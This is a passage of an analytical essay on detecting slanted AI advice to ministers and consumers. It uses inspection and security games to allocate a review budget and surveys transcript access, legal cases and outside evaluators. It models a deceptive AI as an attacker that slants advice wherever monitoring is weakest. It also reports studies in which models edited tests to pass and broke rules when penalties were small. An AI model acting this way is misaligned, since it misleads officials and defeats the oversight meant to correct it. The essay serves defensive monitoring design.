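A shift like this also isn't proof of slanted advice. The new version may have been trained on better economics, or oil prices may have changed what people ask. Comparing two versions, or advice to officials with advice to consumers, can reveal a slant only if it differs between them.

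### Inspection games

The calculations so far treat p as fixed. But a model that responded to monitoring might slant its advice wherever reviewers looked least, and the defender's choices would then affect p. According to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, starting with arms control. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and another party, the inspectee, who may gain by breaking the rules.

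*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and inspectors check one passenger in 20, a fare dodger pays €3 on average, the same as an honest passenger. With fewer checks, dodging is cheaper, so the right rate of inspection is the fare divided by the fine.

Some passengers still dodge the fare at that rate of checking. In equilibrium, the share who dodge equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If each check costs €1.50, one passenger in 40 will travel without a ticket, and the fines will exactly cover the cost of the checks.

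In arms control the inspector wants no violations at all. If a violation is worth d to a state when nobody detects it, and detection costs the state b, then the state does better by complying whenever the chance of detection is greater than:

d ÷ (b + d)

If an undetected violation is worth as much as detection would cost, the inspector needs a detection probability above one half.

If the state always complies, inspections produce only false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop. Once inspections stop, the state again has an incentive to violate. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this cycle by announcing a strategy in advance and credibly committing to it despite the false alarms. A ministry that had read 12,000 clean transcripts in a year and dealt with 120 false alarms would also be tempted to stop. A fixed annual review budget would make stopping harder.

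Police at Los Angeles International Airport applied a related idea in August 2007, when they began using a program called ARMOR to choose where to put vehicle checkpoints. Until then they had rotated the checkpoints in a set order, which an attacker could learn by watching. They later used ARMOR to choose patrol routes for dogs too. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the scheduling as a game in which the police commit to a set of probabilities and the attacker studies them before picking a target.

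The program randomises, but it favours the more valuable targets. In one example, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B lead to more valuable targets than road C. A likely schedule puts the checkpoints on A and B 70 per cent of the time, on A and C 15 per cent, and on B and C 15 per cent. Roads A and B are then each covered 85 per cent of the time and road C 30 per cent, so no road is predictably unguarded.

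In the researchers' model, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six units placed with equal probability. That result depends on the payoffs they put into the model, but it has some independent support. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the weighted schedules also did better against human volunteers who played the attacker in a laboratory game.

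The equivalent for AI advice would be to select transcripts at random, with a higher chance of selection for consequential subjects and some chance for everything else. Reading only what a classifier flags is more like the old rotation, because reviewers would never see transcripts from a model that didn't trigger the classifier.

### Splitting a budget between officials and consumers

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) uses a simple version of this game in which each target has one payoff if the defender covers it and another if not. This version fits the choice between reviewing AI advice to officials and reviewing consumer conversations quite well.

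The attacker here is a model that slants its advice. Success is worth 100 to it through officials and 40 through consumers, and getting caught costs it 100 on either route. It gets 0 if it gives honest advice. The defender has a budget of 10 units. Certain detection would cost 10 units among officials and 30 among consumers, and partial detection costs proportionally less. If a is the chance of detection among officials and b the chance among consumers, the budget requires:

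10a + 30b = 10

The attacker's average payoffs are:

- through officials: 100(1 − a) − 100a = 100 − 200a
- through consumers: 40(1 − b) − 100b = 40 − 140b

The attacker will take the better of the two routes, so the defender should shift review budget toward that route until both are equally good for the attacker. Setting 100 − 200a equal to 40 − 140b and using the budget gives a = 0.43 and b = 0.19.

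| How the defender splits the budget | a | b | Payoff through officials | Payoff through consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on officials | 1.00 | 0 | −100 | 40 |
| Everything on consumers | 0 | 0.33 | 100 | −7 |
| Equal chance of detection | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 | 5 |
| Half the money each | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 17 |
| Best split | 0.43 | 0.19 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

If slanted advice is equally likely to be detected in both settings, the attacker can still gain 50 through officials. Under the best split of the monitoring budget, an official's slanted briefing is more than twice as likely to be found as a consumer's slanted answer. More of the money still goes to monitoring consumer conversations, 5.7 units against 4.3 for officials, because detection costs three times as much there.

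Even with the best split, the attacker still gains more from slanting than from honesty. To remove that advantage, the defender would need a = 0.5 and b = 0.29, which would take about 13.6 units. A defender with 10 units can therefore limit the damage but can't deter the attacker.

The model also seems wrong to assume that equal increases in detection always take the defender the same amount of resources. In the formula for the chance of at least one catch, each extra review adds less to that chance than the one before.

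### Would a model be deterred?

The allocation assumes that the attacker weighs the risk of getting caught. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody can directly measure deterrence at an airport, because that would require counting the attacks that didn't happen. Deterrence is easier to test with AI models, because researchers can run the same task with and without a warning, but no such experiment has yet used slanted advice.

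In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a test that contradicted the instructions. A model could pass only by cheating, either by editing the test or by writing code that made an exception for it. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions warned that every file change would be "logged and reviewed by a human auditor".

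The warning had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing. Two Claude models never cheated in any condition, so a warning couldn't improve them. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86, 69 and 65 per cent of runs. The warning mentioned no penalty, so the experiment tested the threat of inspection rather than of punishment. Clear instructions worked much better than the warning for this task. In a later test without the warning, Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, and all seven models they tried stopped cheating.

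Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, did include a penalty. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a toner supplier. The law required an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule firmly and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it.

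The researchers then added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4's from 100 to 48 per cent, while five models still complied every time. Breaking the law was profitable on average because the fine equalled the saving and was unlikely to be imposed. So some models behaved like the attacker in an inspection game, but only after the instructions mentioned the fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study in which parents collected their children late more often after nurseries introduced a fine.

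This suggests that telling a model about weak monitoring could be worse than telling it nothing. But the company would have paid the fine rather than the model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how a model would react to the prospect of retraining.

Experiments in which AI agents can punish one another also give little support for deterrence. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a 2026 paper on games of cooperation, the option to punish raised people's final contributions to a common pot by about 12 tokens but lowered AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment. I give these results less weight than the purchasing experiment because tokens in a game may mean nothing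 to a language model.

Suppose a model can't be deterred and doesn't adapt, so it slants its advice on both routes regardless of the risk. Each unit of the budget then catches 10 points of harm if spent on officials, but only 1.3 if spent on consumers. The defender should therefore spend the whole budget on officials. That would catch all of the harm there and none of the harm to consumers, for a total of 100 points out of 140, compared with about 51 for the best split from the game.

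A model could adapt without calculating anything, though. *Inspection and crime prevention*, by Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, studies an inspection game in which people copy others who seem to be doing well instead of working out their own best strategy. Training could have a similar effect on a model. If a developer corrected slanted advice only in the conversations it could read, later versions might keep the slant in the kinds of conversation it couldn't. This is speculative, but it's a reason to keep some review on both routes even if warnings have no effect.

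### Does one catch end both routes?

In the worked example, the attacker picks one route. A model that slanted its advice to everyone would use both routes at once, and the result would depend on what happens after reviewers catch a slanted answer.

If a catch on one route has no effect on the other, the attacker gets 13.5 from each with the best split, or 27 in total. If a catch on either route instead leads the developer to withdraw the model everywhere, the attacker succeeds only if it escapes detection on both, with a probability of (1 − 0.43) × (1 − 0.19), or about 46 per cent. Its average payoff from using both routes is then 0.46 × 140 − 0.54 × 100, or about 10, which is less than it would get from one route alone. Sharing alarms between the routes would therefore reduce the attacker's average payoff by about 17 points without any extra reviewing.

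Faults found in consumer chats are probably easier to fix than faults found in a ministry's logs. The developer can fix the model for everyone who uses that version, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A ministry can stop using the model and complain, but it may not be able to show the developer a confidential transcript, and the developer may then be unable to reproduce the fault.

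Slanting advice to officials is more attractive when the penalty for getting caught is small. If the attacker's penalty for being caught by a ministry were only 20 instead of 100, the best split would be a = 0.64 and b = 0.12, and the attacker would be left with about 23 instead of 13.5. The defender would have to detect much more among officials and would still end up worse off.

### How much is each route worth?

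The values of 100 and 40 are the least certain numbers in the worked case. Experiments on mass persuasion offer a starting point for estimating the consumer value.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, the models were more persuasive than ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Among the people the researchers later surveyed again, a single conversation with a model moved views by an average of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale.

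Five to ten months later, only 1.9 points of that remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the model raised more than three times as much as the canvassers on the day, but neither detectably affected a new donation about four and a half months later.

If a model persuaded one voter in five this way, average support for a fuel-tax cut would rise by about 2.6 points at first, and about 0.4 points of that would remain after some months. That could matter in a close vote but probably not otherwise. The lasting effect could be larger if people talked to the model every week, but the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, the number of people exposed can matter more than how persuasive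 each message is.

These figures may also overstate how much a model could persuade people covertly. The researchers told the models to persuade, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, with about 37 checkable claims each. A model that had to look neutral while answering a short question would presumably have less effect.

No comparable measurement exists for ministers. The effect on them might be smaller, since the model's advantage over human persuaders shrank from 7.0 to 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue. But officials are more valuable targets because they can read a briefing and make a decision the same day, whereas most of the effect on a voter may fade before they vote. If slanted advice to one minister raised the chance of a tax cut worth £3 billion a year by ten percentage points, it would shift £300 million a year on average.

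It is therefore reasonable to value the official route more highly, but the ratio of 100 to 40 is a guess. The best split doesn't depend strongly on this ratio. The table keeps the official route's value at 100 and varies the consumer route's.

| Value of success through consumers | a | b | Share of budget spent on consumers | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 50% | 0 |
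| 40 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 57% | 13.5 |
| 60 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 63% | 26 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% | 50 |

A fivefold increase in the value of the consumer route moves only a quarter of the budget. Similarly, when Taylor and colleagues multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, ARMOR's checkpoint schedules barely changed. But they warn that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the best schedule by any amount.

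The cost of detection matters more here. If restrictions on reading officials' conversations tripled the cost of detection among officials, from 10 units to 30, the best split would put 94 per cent of the budget into monitoring them. Even then, the chance of detection among them would be only 31 per cent, and the attacker's payoff would rise from 13.5 to about 37.

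## Who should be allowed to read the transcripts?

An independent public body with security-cleared staff would probably be the best reader of officials' conversations, and software could help the staff choose which transcripts to open. For consumer conversations, outsiders can learn a good deal from totals without reading anyone's chats. The EU's AI law and the main voluntary commitments of 2026 don't require this kind of independent review or the sharing of totals with outsiders.

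### What a government's questions give away

A finance minister's question can be secret even if she attaches no document. If, three weeks before the budget, she asks a model how quickly petrol stations pass on a fuel-tax cut, anyone who reads the question can guess what she is considering, and a fuel trader could make money from it. Removing names from the transcript wouldn't help much, because the question itself is sensitive.

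Officials also need to think aloud. The minister may want to ask what would happen if she let several haulage firms go bankrupt, even though she doesn't intend to. If she expects the opposition to read that question within a year, she will probably stop asking such questions or ask them on her own phone. In Britain she already has some reason to worry, because freedom of information law covers official use of chatbots. Intrusive monitoring could push the most important conversations into personal accounts.

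Reading a government's questions would also give a developer power over that government. In November, California sued OpenAI over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a "loss of control" of its AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If Bonta's lawyers had asked ChatGPT to find the weak points in their case, and OpenAI's staff could read the conversation, the company could learn what worried the state before the first hearing. OpenAI might never look, but a state would be unwise to rely on that. A ministry negotiating a price with a developer, or drafting rules for it, has the same problem.

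The concern about company power applies only if the developer reads the transcripts, while the need for secrecy is a reason to exclude anyone without a security clearance. The concern about candour is greatest when the readers have a political interest, so a minister might well object more to a parliamentary committee reading the transcripts than to a foreign engineer doing so.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

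For consumers, the main worry is that a company stores a conversation for one reason and someone else reads it for another. Government agencies already ask OpenAI for users' content, and a citizen who thinks the police might read her question about drugs or debt may decide not to ask it. It is hard to measure how often this happens because unasked questions aren't recorded.

The *New York Times* copyright case shows how private chats can reach unexpected readers. The newspaper and other publishers and authors accuse OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their work without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new conversations after that September, but the two sides were still arguing about who could read the ones it already had.

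Lee (2026) writes in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected the proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had to produce the whole sample because even unrelated conversations could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' work.

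The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Lee puts the sample at 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's logs. At that rate, someone who had 200 conversations in those two years had a 63 per cent chance that at least one was in the sample (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). But Lee also mentions "tens of billions" of logs, which would make the share smaller. With 20 billion logs, the chance would be 18 per cent.

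OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, warned that releasing the logs would ignore longstanding privacy standards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports. Stein agreed that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected them: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting how the lawyers may use the evidence. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones are tapped, because the users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily. That is true, but few users can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read those messages.

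A prompt like Peter Kyle's, which gave his job title instead of his name, might still identify its author after OpenAI had removed every name and email address. The production order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, so it excluded the US Treasury's conversations, but the sample could have included conversations from a minister's personal account.

The publishers won the dispute over the 20 million conversations, but the lawsuit continues. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The news organisations later asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and hiding its ability to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August,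 OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). On November 2, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

The case is a better argument against storing conversations than against scanning them, because a court can't order a developer to hand over messages that a classifier checked and didn't keep. But a developer that wants to detect a gradual slant has to keep some kind of record. It could record how often the model recommended a fuel-tax cut each week and delete the text. That record would show a rise from 50 to 52 per cent but wouldn't help anyone find out why.

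### Five possible readers

The objections are easier to weigh with particular readers in mind. The table compares five that might read officials' conversations.

| Reader | What it could see | Whose interests it serves | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's own staff | Whole conversations, the source papers and the final decision | The minister and the department | Staff hide embarrassing advice, or use the logs to watch colleagues |
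| An inspector general or parliamentary body | Whatever it has the legal power to demand | The public and the legislature | The logs expire before it asks, or a member leaks them for party advantage |
| Cleared developer staff | Conversations on systems the developer runs, and the model itself | The developer | The company learns the government's plans, or plays down a fault in its product |
| An outside auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Whoever pays it, and its own reputation | Narrow access, redactions, or too much to read |
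| An automated reviewer | Every conversation, though it reports only categories or counts | Whoever writes its questions | It makes errors that nobody can check |

The department's staff have the best information, because they can compare a briefing with the paper the minister's adviser uploaded. But they work for the minister, and may not want to tell her that a model misled her into a tax cut she has already announced. Cleared developer staff would understand the model best. OpenAI says it has such staff for its military network. They are the only readers in the table whose access directly raises the problem of company power.

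An inspector general has less reason to protect either the minister or the developer. The department could keep the logs under its own encryption keys, as Anthropic already lets firms do, and let a small security-cleared team read a random sample and anything that software flags. To protect candour, the team could publish the patterns it finds but keep the questions secret.

Reading the transcripts wouldn't take many people. If twenty ministries each selected 1,000 conversations a month, about 13 full-time readers could read them all at five minutes per transcript. Judging whether each briefing was fair would take longer, especially for readers who had to look up the evidence.

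### Problems with outside auditors

Outside auditors could read the transcripts, though recent experience with them at AI companies is mixed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which three researchers, two of them from METR, had six days in total on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they wrote had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

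One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, so the researchers' conclusions about the attackers' motives deserve some caution. Reviewers of slanted advice would have an even harder job, because they need to find missing details.

Auditors can also have commercial ties to the company they examine. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company) and will pay for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company. This conflict would be smaller if a government chose and paid the auditor, but the auditor might avoid embarrassing the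 government.

Redactions are another problem. In November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic is developing AI, based on internal data and interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying the company had "redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. A finance ministry would have equally good reasons to redact most of a report on its fuel-tax briefings.

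### What can a reviewer learn from categories alone?

Anthropic (2026) has tried letting outsiders study conversations without reading them. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each analysed roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May. A researcher wrote a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered it for every conversation. Software then grouped the answers, and the researcher saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

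The method can produce useful findings. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo, and that people brought such work to Claude most often when they wanted professional guidance. The groups could publish results inconvenient for Anthropic, which could review drafts only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules.

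But a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and Anthropic says these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the chats. Its own researchers revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside researchers couldn't because every new dataset needed a privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

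A government could adapt this method to look for slanted advice. The reviewer could check whether each briefing leaves out a major drawback of the option it favours, then report the percentage that do for each department. The reviewer would need to run on the government's own computers and use a different developer's model, because Claude might miss omissions that it tends to make itself. A few people with security clearance would also have to read some of the flagged conversations to check the percentages.

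Privacy is harder to protect when a category contains few conversations. If a category contained only three conversations from the minister's office, its title alone might reveal what she was planning. The reviewer could leave out any category with fewer than 50 conversations, but then it would fail to report 20 slanted briefings about fuel tax.

### Checks that need no one's conversation

A government can test a model without opening any transcripts. Each of the four checks below would miss some kinds of slant.

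#### Prepared questions

A tester writes questions with known good answers and sends them through the system officials use. The tester asks each question about 90 times as a "minister" and about 90 times as a "junior analyst", which is enough to detect a shift from 50 to 70 per cent. Fifty questions would need about 9,000 answers. At a 5 per cent significance level, two or three questions would probably show a difference by chance, so the tester should repeat any that show a difference.

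This would miss a slant on any subject the tester didn't think of, and a model that recognised the test might behave better than usual. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is "very difficult" to make such results informative outside the settings tested.

#### Comparison with the public version

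The tester sends the same questions to the official system and the public product. If the answers differ, the cause could be a fault the developer introduced when adapting the model for government, or different search tools or instructions.

The comparison can easily miss a slant aimed at officials. Suppose the model recommends a fuel-tax cut at these invented rates:

| | User says she is a minister | User says she runs a shop |
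|---|---|---|
| Official system | 70% | 50% |
| Public product | 70% | 50% |

The two systems behave identically, and the slant appears only when the tester changes the user's job. If the model favoured the cut for everyone, all four numbers would match and the test would show no slant.

#### A second model

For a major decision, the minister's staff could give the same source paper to a model from another developer. They shouldn't show the second model the first one's briefing, because that might influence its answer. USAi already offers models from several developers, so this would be easy for many US agencies.

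If two models each had a 5 per cent chance of omitting the £3 billion cost of the tax cut, and their errors were independent, both would omit it only 0.25 per cent of the time. But their developers train them on much of the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Using a second model also means another company could see the question, unless the government controls the computer it runs on. If the models disagree, an official still has to work out which one is right.

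#### Proof of the model version

The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the model that passed the tests, and the government can use remote attestation to check that its hardware is running the same model. Without this check, a good test result in March may be weak evidence about the model that answers the minister in June.

The proof would miss any slant already in the approved version. It would also miss changes outside the model, such as new standing instructions or a search tool that returns different studies, unless the fingerprint covers those too.

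I would start with the prepared questions because they take few resources and can directly test whether the model treats ministers differently. A second model is more useful for a single large decision, when there is time to resolve disagreements.

### EU rules on keeping logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and follow how the system operates. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, whereas GSA keeps raw text on USAi for 30 days. But the Act doesn't generally require logs to contain the whole conversation, so a log that meets the legal requirements could still be useless for judging advice.

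These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2027 date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and the 2028 date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

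A minister's general chatbot probably won't be covered even then. The list includes systems for assessing asylum claims, deciding who gets public benefits and screening job applicants, but not those for general policy advice. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a developer wouldn't market a general assistant for that purpose. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover some of the most consequential advice.

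### The embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since done more to meet its pledge. In October, it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

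Customer data is off limits even to the outsiders with the best access to Anthropic. METR might discover that Anthropic's training rewards one-sided answers, but it presumably couldn't read what Claude told a minister. This restriction protects customers, and many governments would insist on it, but it also prevents these outsiders from checking the advice officials receive.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the four assessors it announced in November will focus on models "during training and internal use". Their tasks differ:

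- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will look for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The two organisations haven't yet agreed the scope of a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
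- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it will examine how well they capture deception and manipulation.

Transluce's review is the most relevant to slanted advice because it could report that OpenAI's tests don't cover such advice. Some of the assessors will also see training data, which may include conversations from consumers who haven't opted out. None of the descriptions mentions conversations from governments.

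Several AI safety researchers say that this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones is also critical, though its parent company is suing OpenAI.

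The criticism about access looks fair, but the assessors won some useful rights. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly what it couldn't examine and how redactions affect its conclusions. That would help a government decide how much weight to give a favourable report.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

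The companies promised to monitor the alignment of their models, which could include checking for slanted advice. But the accord names only cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems without permission. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. Avani Desai, who has a commercial interest because her company sells AI audits, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable when each company picks its own auditor.

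The White House met the six companies on December 3 and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

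A company could meet all these deadlines without anyone checking whether its model gives officials one-sided advice. But the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so the US government could ask them to have the auditors test for one-sided advice too.
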